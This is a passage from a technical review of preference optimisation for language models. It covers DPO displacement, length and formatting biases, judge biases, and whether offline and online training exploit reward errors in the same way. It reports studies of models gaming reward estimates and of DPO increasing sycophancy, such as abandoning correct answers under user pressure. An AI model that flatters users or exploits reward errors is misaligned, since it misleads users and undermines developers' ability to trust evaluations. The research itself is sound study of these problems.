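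Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect by training Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons. They tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses and of several variations, including rewordings by ChatGPT. Almost all of these responses became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses only from −130 to −90.

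Probability therefore concentrated on the tokens the model already favoured, whether or not raters would have liked the result. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. However, they measured probabilities on existing responses, so their results do not show how often the trained model repeated itself when generating its own text.

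They also tested a seemingly counterintuitive remedy: including the rejected responses in the supervised stage, so that these responses were less unlikely when DPO began. This reduced the squeezing effect. The table gives the resulting model's win rate against one with ordinary supervised training, after the same amount of DPO for both.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
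| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse at first, as one would expect from imitating rejected responses, but better after DPO. This is evidence that squeezing lowers quality, though the two judges disagree about how much. The extra training also changed the reference policy, so some of the gain may come from that change instead.

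Squeezing should be worst when the responses come from people or other models, because the trained model will probably assign them low probability. But squeezing can't fully explain displacement, since Razin and colleagues found a severe case with responses that each model had generated itself. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports displacement in online reinforcement learning too, where long and unlikely incorrect responses can dominate the gradient.

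DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well, which should limit squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, argues that this reduction is often too weak when the model can already easily tell the rejected response from the preferred one.

### How far the likelihood can fall

A moderate fall in likelihood, short of a collapse, may help. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this effect in two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained each for up to one epoch with DPO, IPO or a hinge loss, using six levels of regularisation for each method. They then used a separate reward model to compare the trained models' responses to 433 prompts with those of other chat models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

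The best policies assigned intermediate likelihood to preferred responses, rather than the highest likelihood to preferred responses and the lowest to rejected ones. A curve with a single bend fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with a typical error about a quarter lower for both models. The length of the policies' responses did not correlate significantly with likelihood, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the pattern.

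Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to diversity. As the preferred responses became less likely, the models used a wider range of wording, and their win probability rose. With further training, diversity kept increasing but the responses got worse. They also propose warning signs for this turning point, based on how the model spreads probability across possible next tokens.

The best likelihood for preferred responses also depended on the task. On two sets of factual questions, models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood answered more accurately, so a developer who lowers this likelihood to improve open-ended writing may lose some factual recall.

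These results agree with the rise and fall that Rafailov and colleagues found, and extend it to larger models. They have the same limitation, because likelihood changed together with the policy's distance from the reference. The team also changed likelihood more directly, by adding a supervised loss on preferred responses. Performance barely changed when this loss had little effect on likelihood, and raising likelihood too far could lower the win probability.

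### Losses that keep preferred responses likely

Several methods change the DPO loss to prevent displacement. DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy:

L = −E[ log σ( β( ρ − λ max(0, log( π_ref(y_w) / π(y_w) )) ) ) ]

Here ρ is the difference of log-ratios, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 2 and that of the rejected response by 10. Then ρ = 8, and the DPO loss is lower than at the start of training. With λ = 5, the penalty is 5 × 2 = 10, so the quantity in the inner brackets is −2 and the loss is higher than at the start. The penalty disappears once the preferred response regains its original probability.

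In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead weaken the effect of the rejected response by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor s, usually between 0.5 and 1, where s = 1 gives ordinary DPO. They show that a smaller s makes the preferred response more likely than DPO would if the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions. This held for 71% of the pairs they tested with a Llama 3 8B model. A smaller s also reduces the margin between the two responses, which they predicted for 82% of pairs.

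Setting s slightly above one has the opposite effect. At s = 1.05, the Llama model soon produced unreadable text, which shows how much damage lowering the probability of rejected responses can do when nothing balances it.

At s = 0.95, DPO-Shift had a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out preferred responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the average log-probability of these responses was about 1.4 nats per token lower under DPO. Keeping preferred responses more likely did not improve MT-Bench scores at this setting. With Llama 3 8B, DPO-Shift scored 6.44 and DPO scored 6.51, and with Qwen 2 7B both scored 6.88.

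Other values of s scored higher, up to 6.74 for Llama, but choosing the best of many settings favours the new method. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons with DPO when s was close to one. But the judge in those comparisons was given the dataset's reference answer and told to reward similarity to it, which helps a method designed to keep such answers likely.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty itself. They consider penalties of the form

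Σ π_ref(y) g(t), where t = π(y) / π_ref(y)

The KL divergence corresponds to g(t) = t log t, where t is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This function is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. When the penalty sums over all possible responses, their probabilities must add up to one, so the penalty is lowest at the reference policy. But the DPO loss also follows from an objective that sums only over the responses in the dataset. Lowering those responses' probabilities below their reference values then reduces the penalty. If some unseen response has at least as high an estimated reward, the best policy for this objective gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

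This result concerns optimal policies, which training may not reach. It suggests choosing a function g whose minimum is at t ≥ 1. The team proves that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but leaves open whether it is sufficient. Their method, SquaredPO, uses g(t) = (log t)²/2. This divides β by t separately for each response in the loss, so β doubles for a response whose probability has halved.

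Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on the Reddit summarisation data at β = 0.01, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the original model.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO reduced displacement and avoided the decline, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's. The change in the penalty may also have kept the whole policy closer to the reference, which is another possible reason for its stability.

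### When displacement signals a loss of quality

Pipano and colleagues' experiment also shows why the start of displacement is a poor warning of declining quality. Under DPO, many preferred responses had already lost probability after one epoch, when the win rate was still slightly above 50%. Of those responses, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three epochs. Because their likelihood was falling both before and after quality began to decline, a developer could not have used its direction alone to decide when to stop.

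Quality can also fall without displacement, while the likelihood of preferred responses stays stable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) examines a form of DPO that adds a supervised loss on preferred responses. The implicit reward of these responses stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2. The model still lost ability on tasks that the training did not target.

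Displacement is most worrying when the two responses in a pair are nearly equivalent and the likely alternatives are much worse, as with two refusals of an unsafe request. It is also a bad sign if the likelihood of the preferred responses falls far below the range in which similar runs performed best, especially if probability is collapsing onto a few tokens. In other cases, developers cannot tell from this likelihood whether the model has found better or worse answers, so they need to sample new responses and have them judged.

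## Length and other biases in the preference labels

The mechanisms described so far can damage a policy even if every label agrees with the gold judgement. In practice, raters often favour other features as well, such as length. A proxy can therefore be wrong because there are too few comparisons (data error) or because raters favour the wrong feature (label bias). Collecting more comparisons from the same raters corrects only data error.

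Suppose a concise answer is better than a padded one by 0.5 units of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters who judge only quality prefer the concise answer 62% of the time. Raters who also give the padded answer a one-unit bonus prefer it 62% of the time. The table shows how often a majority of the labels favour the padded answer.

| Number of labels | Raters who judge only quality | Raters who favour length |
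|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 72% |
| 101 | 1% | 99% |

Testing on new pairs labelled by the biased raters would not reveal the mistake. A model that always chose the padded answer would predict 62% of their labels correctly, the best possible score, while a model that always chose the better answer would predict only 38%.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from a bias that all raters share, because the labels would look the same if the favoured feature really did make responses better. It also shows how much optimisation can amplify such a bias. If the bias adds c to the reward, the best policy multiplies the odds of a response with the feature, relative to the same response without it, by exp(c/β). With c = 0.1, raters choose the response with the feature only 52.5% of the time when the two are otherwise equal, but the policy's odds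 are multiplied by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.05.

### Longer answers under DPO

Length is the best-studied case. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and many fell well outside the dataset's range of lengths. Smaller values of β led to longer answers.

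In a two-epoch run on the dialogues at β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. This plateau is not itself overoptimisation, but GPT-4 judged the answers, and its preference for long ones could have hidden a decline in quality.

Park and colleagues then subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives

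L = −E[ log σ( βρ + α( |y_w| − |y_l| ) ) ]

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The added term accounts for part of the preference when the preferred response is longer, so the policy learns less from that pair. With α = 0.05 and a preferred response that is 20 tokens longer, the weight on the pair's gradient at the start of training is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 20 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

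The penalty kept answers much closer to their original length. At the same β, the change in win rate was small and not significant. The benefit was clearer when policies with equally long answers were compared. Some penalised policies with a small β matched the answer length of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. In the two-epoch comparison, the penalised policy improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers little more than half as long.

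Later results are less favourable to the penalty. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling family of models, found that ordinary DPO outperformed a length-regularised version, particularly in mathematics and coding. When Ferrara and colleagues applied the penalty to a 0.5-billion-parameter model at a published strength of α = 0.02, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their length before DPO. The share of answers with Markdown formatting also rose to 70%, higher than under ordinary DPO, so a penalty on one feature can increase another.

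### How much of the implicit reward length explains

To find out why answers grew so much, Park and colleagues measured how well length predicts the implicit reward. Length explained 30–46% of the variance in that reward for the policies' own answers, but little or none for the dataset's responses. They conclude that DPO, like reinforcement learning against a reward model, exploits errors that appear outside the training data.

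Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis to three model sizes and to checkpoints throughout training. On answers that each policy wrote to held-out prompts, they fitted

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = γ |y| + error

and recorded the share of variance that length explained. It was much higher for the model with 1 billion parameters than for those with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. At every size, it was also higher under a smaller KL budget. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move from the reference, relies more on simple features such as length. This is compatible with the longer answers at small β, because a policy can write longer answers while other features account for more of the variation in its implicit reward.

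However, some of the correlation may be arithmetic. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and on the policy's own responses each token adds a positive amount on average. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response has a log-ratio of about 10 and a 200-token response about 20, even if the policy has no preference for length. The regression alone therefore cannot show that biased labels caused the correlation. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues that DPO's optimisation process is sensitive to length. Its modified loss improved performance with answers 10–40% shorter.

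The decline in these experiments remained when Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty, so longer answers cannot be its only cause. With Pythia 2.8B, the penalty did change the relationship between KL divergence and win rate. The penalised policies did better after a correction for length, but worse than ordinary DPO over part of the range of KL budgets.

### Judges that favour long answers

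As the earlier example of a padded response showed, a judge that shares the labels' preference for length can hide a decline in quality. Real judges can be very sensitive to length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked a GPT-4 model to answer either concisely or in detail. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

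log-odds of a win = model term + φ tanh(Δ/s) + instruction term

Here Δ is the difference in length between the model's answer and the opponent's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the fitted effect of length. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting Δ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

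The correction narrowed the GPT-4 model's range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is uncertain. Several of the AlpacaEval 2 experiments described earlier used this correction.

Length-controlled win rates still depend partly on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's score between 23% and 29% by changing the length it was told to write. The correction also treats the whole effect of length as bias, although some longer answers win because they contain more useful information. It does not correct for other biases, such as the preference for lists, bold text, links and emojis that *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models.

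The size and direction of the bias also depend on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judge models favoured padded versions of answers, while a Claude model slightly favoured the originals. Comparing judges with different biases can therefore show whether a gain depends on length.

### Formatting, agreement and confidence

Ferrara and colleagues tested other features in a controlled experiment. They signed every response in UltraFeedback with a first name that signals a gender and a race, then simulated raters who favoured some names by a known amount. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters signed with women's names 50% of the time before DPO and 96% of the time after. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters shifted by a similar amount.

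Their own method adds a term to the DPO loss that represents the raters' bias:

L = −E[ log σ( βρ + θ(δ_w − δ_l) ) ]

The indicator δ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and training fits θ together with the policy. The term works like Park's length penalty, but its strength is learned from the data rather than set by the developer. It removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names without lowering the judge's score. Developers must still specify the feature in advance and decide that it should not count as quality.

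A second experiment used 30,847 judgements by real raters, who preferred markedly longer responses about 73% of the time and responses with Markdown about as often. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and the larger model's by 68, but barely changed how often either used Markdown. The strength of a bias in the labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much DPO will amplify it.

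A model can come to agree with the user more often even when the preference labels do not favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) studies OLMo 3 7B, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. When challenged on 1,000 factual questions it had answered correctly, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

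About half of the DPO pairs contained a preferred response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often. The team used these pairs for two controls:

- DPO on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. With the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%.
- On the full dataset, supervised training on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other preference losses matched or exceeded it.

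The controls show that most of the effect comes from the contrast between the two models' responses. Yet the preferred responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Removing 60,000 suspect pairs did not help, and the problem grew with the size of the dataset. Neither data errors nor a simple preference for agreement in the labels therefore explains the problem. The policy seems to have learned a general difference between the two models that also affects how they respond to pressure. The result may not hold for larger models or other forms of flattery, and in Tülu 3, another open model, agreement fell slightly during the original DPO stage.

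Evidence from human preference data is similarly mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three datasets and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

DPO can also make models less able to recognise their own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and 44.7% or 46.3% afterwards, depending on the version of the training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares DPO with supervised training on the same correct answers. DPO made a Qwen3-4B model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy, while supervised training left the model well calibrated. The rejected responses were wrong labels or empty text, so a rater preference for a confident tone cannot explain this result.

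### Whether the policy is exploiting the labels

If raters like long or flattering answers, a policy that provides them may have learned the labels correctly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take this view of agreement with users. They show that a bias towards agreement can persist even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and therefore describe sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure of reward modelling. The experiment with signatures fits this account, since DPO learned a preference that the simulated raters had. The large shift fits too, because even the best policy for biased labels amplifies the bias.

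Other evidence suggests that models can mispredict what raters want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of original and rewritten answers. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (0.36).

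In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured. Those answers may often have been better in other ways, and a model trained on them can wrongly learn to reward the format itself. Adding pairs that differ only in format could correct this mistake, but adding more pairs of the same kind would not. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rewritten answer was always the rejected one, which reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. They studied reward models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in DPO policies.

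The most direct test of a DPO policy would be to have the original raters compare its long answers with shorter versions of the same content. If they preferred the long answers, the policy would have learned their taste, and any fault would lie in the labels. If they preferred the short ones, the policy would have extended a pattern in the data beyond the point where it holds. That would resemble Gao and colleagues' example of a reward model that keeps favouring length, and could fairly be called "exploitation". Park and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, not the original raters, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

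## Offline and online exploitation compared

The parallel between offline overoptimisation and the exploitation of a reward model rests on four premises:

- Both methods optimise an estimate of people's preferences that comes from a finite set of comparisons.
- Under both, quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy.
- Under both, the estimate is least accurate for responses unlike those in the data.
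- Under both, training steers the policy towards the estimate's errors.

If the two premises about the estimate hold, the failures are statistically analogous, because the same gaps in the data permit the same kinds of mistake. The failures are behaviourally analogous only if the two training processes also treat those mistakes in the same way, so that lessons about one carry over to the other.

### The same comparisons and, in theory, the same policy

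The most secure premise is that both methods optimise an estimate from finite comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the reward model in online training learns only from the preference dataset, so sampling from the policy adds no information about what people want. They also prove that online and offline training have the same best policies, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and that each stage finds its exact optimum. This result holds regardless of the dataset's size or how well it covers the possible responses.

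Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly different result in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They prove that every policy PPO can find by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, including policies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. However, PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. Their example, like that of Liu and colleagues, has three responses and a single comparison, but its reference policy never gives the third response. A policy that gives this response 90% of the time can still have a DPO loss of zero, but PPO cannot produce that policy because the KL penalty would be infinite.

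The difference depends on that probability being exactly zero, but a language model gives almost every text some probability, however small. PPO could therefore also reach the policy in the example if the reward model happened to rate the third response highly enough.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a reason why this is unlikely. Developers usually clip or normalise a reward model's scores, which keeps them within some range from −R to R. The best policy for those scores does at least as well on the KL-penalised objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero:

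E_π[ r ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[ r ]

Online RLHF maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. If the learned reward lies between −R and R, the optimal policy's average reward exceeds the reference's by at most 2R, so the divergence is at most 2R/β. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward can take any value. Song and colleagues use this difference to prove that online training needs data covering only the policies within a certain distance of the reference, while DPO and IPO need data covering every policy they might produce.

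The limit gives less protection when β is smaller. Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good responses almost 50% each and a third response a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A DPO policy that gives them 45%, 45% and 10% fits any comparisons of the first two exactly as well as the reference policy does. A separate reward model would have to score the third response about 43.9β higher than the others to make this policy optimal. At β = 1, a model with scores between −5 and 5 cannot produce a gap that large. At β = 0.1, the required gap is only 4.4, well within that range.

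### One loss used online and offline

Real training runs do not reach exact optima, so theory alone cannot show how similar the two failures are. In May 2024, Tang and colleagues compared them under controlled conditions on four datasets: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They relabelled each dataset with the 11-billion-parameter golden model. They first trained the policies, which had 770 million parameters, to imitate both responses in every pair.

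All the runs used the IPO loss. In the offline runs, the pairs came from the relabelled dataset. In the online runs, the policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a proxy preference model picked the better one. The proxy also had 770 million parameters and was trained on the same relabelled dataset. The team tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online runs, so the comparison should have favoured offline training.

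On all four datasets, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, under both online and offline training. Online policies generally did better at equal divergence and reached higher peak win rates. Their advantage was greatest for summaries and helpfulness, and the difference between the peaks was smaller on the other two datasets.

These results support the claim that quality rises and then falls in both cases, but similar curves are weak evidence of a shared cause. Any process whose benefit grows in proportion to distance, and whose damage grows faster, produces such a curve. For example, if the benefit at distance d is a·d and the damage is b·d², quality peaks at d = a/(2b), whatever the damage consists of.

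### Tests of the online advantage

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap. One was that online training covers a wider variety of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels, and used this record as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Light shuffling did not lower performance, but training in random order was little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset, even though the pairs were the same as in the online run. Chatbot Arena was probably an exception, since shuffled data came much closer to online performance there.

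Poor responses in the original datasets could also have limited offline training. To test this, the team replaced the datasets with pairs generated by the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled by the golden model. The offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point and remained far worse than the online policy that generated its training data.

Tang and colleagues see a conflict with theory here, because theory describes the best IPO policy as an improvement on the policy that wrote the data. The conflict is less clear than it seems. Write μ for the policy that wrote the data. Since μ is itself one of the policies that the objective could select, the best policy's win rate against μ is at least

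½ − β KL(μ ‖ π_ref)

At β = 0.1, this guarantees nothing once μ is 5 nats from the reference policy, so the theoretical optimum could also be worse than μ.

Results on further datasets suggested that the responses' closeness to the starting policy matters more than their quality. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Making the two responses more different did not help by itself.

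Accuracy at ranking pairs did not explain the gap either, since it was a poor predictor of an offline policy's win rate. When the policies ranked pairs of their own responses, none of them, including the online policies, did significantly better than chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the theoretically best policy would rank such pairs perfectly, so all these policies were probably far from optimal.

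The gap between offline and online training might also have come from using a loss that makes rejected responses less likely. To test this, the team tried a loss that only imitates the preferred response in each pair. The gap remained on two of three datasets but largely disappeared on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as training online.

The team also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. Larger policies reached higher peaks, but the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policy size increased. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled online data narrowed much faster.

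Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is important in itself. Their results support this less strongly for the imitation loss and for larger policies, where the variety of the data explained more of the gap between online and offline training. They also did not test models that were state of the art in 2024.

### What the shuffled data imply for theories of coverage

The shuffling experiment contradicts the simple claim that offline training would match online training if it had the same pairs. It is still consistent with Song and colleagues' view that the gap comes from coverage, because their theory requires data that cover every policy DPO might produce, and the record of an online run covers only the policies that occurred during that run. Their result also concerns the worst policy that fits the data well, so it does not predict how any particular run will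 turn out.

The order of the data matters for regularisation as well. IPO's squared penalty has the same gradient as the KL divergence only on pairs from the current policy. In a shuffled dataset, most of the pairs in any batch come from an earlier or later policy. The penalty then acts on the wrong responses, even if the right ones are elsewhere in the dataset. Good coverage may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

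Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, consider this mismatch an important source of the gap. In an example with four responses, they compared the gradient of the offline penalty with that of the true KL divergence. The gradients pointed in similar directions when β was large, but the agreement fell quickly as β became small, and they could even point in opposing directions. Agreement returned when they weighted each pair by its probability under the current policy relative to the reference policy. However, such weights cannot help with a response that is missing from the dataset.

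Song and colleagues tested the role of regularisation in language models. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO. They estimate the penalty from the policy's own responses, which need no labels. The table shows results for Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs.

| Policy size | Method | Win rate (GPT-4 as judge) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
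| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved quality without new judgements, so some of DPO's disadvantage comes from weak regularisation. HyPO did not remove the whole disadvantage, because its win rates were still below those other researchers had reported for PPO.

### Errors where the data are thin

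Song and colleagues constructed a small example that shows how a policy and a reward model can make the same guess about an unseen response. Three responses have two features each, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. If the dataset records only that the second response beat the first, training lowers the weight of the first feature and raises that of the second. If the weights change by −2 and 2, the probabilities become 2%, 12% and, for the unseen third response, 87%.

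Most of the probability has gone to the response that nobody compared, which a linear reward model with the same features would also score highest. If quality increases along this line, both models have generalised correctly, and the policy's most likely response is better than any in the data. If quality peaks at the second response, both models have made the same error by ranking the uncompared response above it.

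Implicit and explicit rewards are less alike in practice. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared how accurately the two kinds of reward model rank pairs of responses, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each kind on one dataset, then tested it on unseen pairs from that dataset and on pairs from others. On the same dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, about what chance would give. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

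The disadvantage appeared both when the prompts changed and when different models wrote the responses. The change in responses is more relevant to overoptimisation, because a policy's responses also change as it moves away from its training data.

Lin and colleagues then used the explicit and implicit reward models separately to label fresh responses for two further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after the initial round of DPO. It rose to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one. Small differences in ranking accuracy can therefore noticeably affect the trained policy.

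Unlike Lin and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues found a gap even on unseen pairs from the training distribution. They also separated the effects of two differences between the models. Calculating the reward as a sum over tokens lowered accuracy, and adding the reference policy, as DPO does, lowered it further. The models that were more accurate on these pairs were also better at choosing among many new responses from a policy.

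*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) addresses the same problem. A simplified case suggests one possible cause. Suppose every response is a single token, the preference dataset contains only "Yes" preferred to "No", and training changes only the model's final layer. Training a policy this way raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". It leaves the logits of "Sure" and "Never" unchanged, so the implicit reward gains no information about which of those two is better.

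An explicit reward model reads the response as part of its input. When training raises the score of "Yes", the score of "Sure" rises too if the model represents the two words similarly. In practice, training a policy changes all its layers, and some of what it learns about one token also spreads to others. But an implicit reward still depends on the probability of the exact wording, whereas an explicit model can give similar scores to different wordings of the same answer.

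Both estimates are therefore least accurate where data are sparse, although their errors differ in size and probably in kind. An explicit reward model is also unreliable in those regions, where Tang and colleagues' preference models lost accuracy.

### Whether training steers towards errors

Online training can find a reward model's mistakes directly, because each update makes the policy sample overrated responses more often. While building their experiment, Tang and colleagues found that their preference models, which read two responses at once, slightly favoured one position even after training with the order randomised. Online training could easily exploit this bias, so the team scored each pair in both orders and used the difference between the two scores.

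This search can find only responses that the model samples during training. A response with a probability of one in a thousand will appear about 100 times in 100,000 samples, so training has many chances to reinforce it. The response with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in the earlier example will almost certainly never appear, however high its score would be. It can become common only if training on other responses first makes it more likely.

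DPO never samples a response or scores one outside the dataset, so it has no loop that finds highly scored responses and reinforces them. The probabilities of unseen responses change only as a side effect of fitting the comparisons, through normalisation and the shared parameters. An overrated response can still gain probability this way. Errors in the implicit reward affect the policy without a search, because the policy and the implicit reward are the same model.

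In a narrower sense, offline training does search for errors. Gradient descent will use any feature that separates preferred from rejected responses, including an accidental one. If the preferred responses in a small dataset happen to contain more commas, the policy can lower the loss by favouring commas. Fitting a separate reward model to the same data carries the same risk, because both methods estimate preferences from that data. Online training then adds a second search for errors.

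Xu and colleagues observed the difference in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and a learned reward model overvalued some responses that the dataset did not cover. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 11% to 23%. PPO optimised the faulty reward model but kept these responses unlikely, because its KL penalty applied to the responses it sampled.

Tang and colleagues found that online training does better than offline training at the same distance from the reference. If the search for errors in the reward model were the main source of harm, online training should do worse. It probably does better because the same search also finds real improvements, which outweigh the errors while the reward model is still fairly accurate.

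### Why a detour through a reward model can help

If a reward model adds no information, its benefit must come from how offline and online training use the comparisons. To isolate that difference, Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both kinds of training on Reddit summaries. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the offline policy and started from the same checkpoint.

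Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, even though both used the same number of training steps and the same hyperparameters. It also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO. This second result bears on the analogy because it shows that the reward model could still distinguish better from worse responses among those the DPO policy generated, so the policy had some faults that the reward model did not share.

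Swamy and colleagues then looked for the cause. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online training still improved the offline policy even when all the original pairs came from a single model, so its benefit does not depend on diverse comparisons.

The explanation they favour is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, checking a route requires only that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A policy faces a similar difficulty with each token, because the value of a token depends on everything that could follow it. With β = 1 and no reference policy, the value of adding token t to the text h is

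q(h, t) = log Σ exp( r(y) )

where the sum runs over all complete responses y that begin with h followed by t. Even a simple reward r can make q complicated. Offline training has to learn q directly from the comparisons. Online training first learns r and then uses computation, in the form of sampling and reinforcement, to find a policy that suits it. If neural networks need less data to learn simple functions, the detour reduces the number of policies that the comparisons must distinguish between.

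Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well at choosing the best of many summaries as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively easy. The account also predicts that the online advantage will disappear when writing a summary is as easy as judging one. With summaries of only two words, a round of online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point. It brought no improvement when ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, replaced human preferences. A model must in effect know the reference summary to judge by this measure, so it could simply write that summary.

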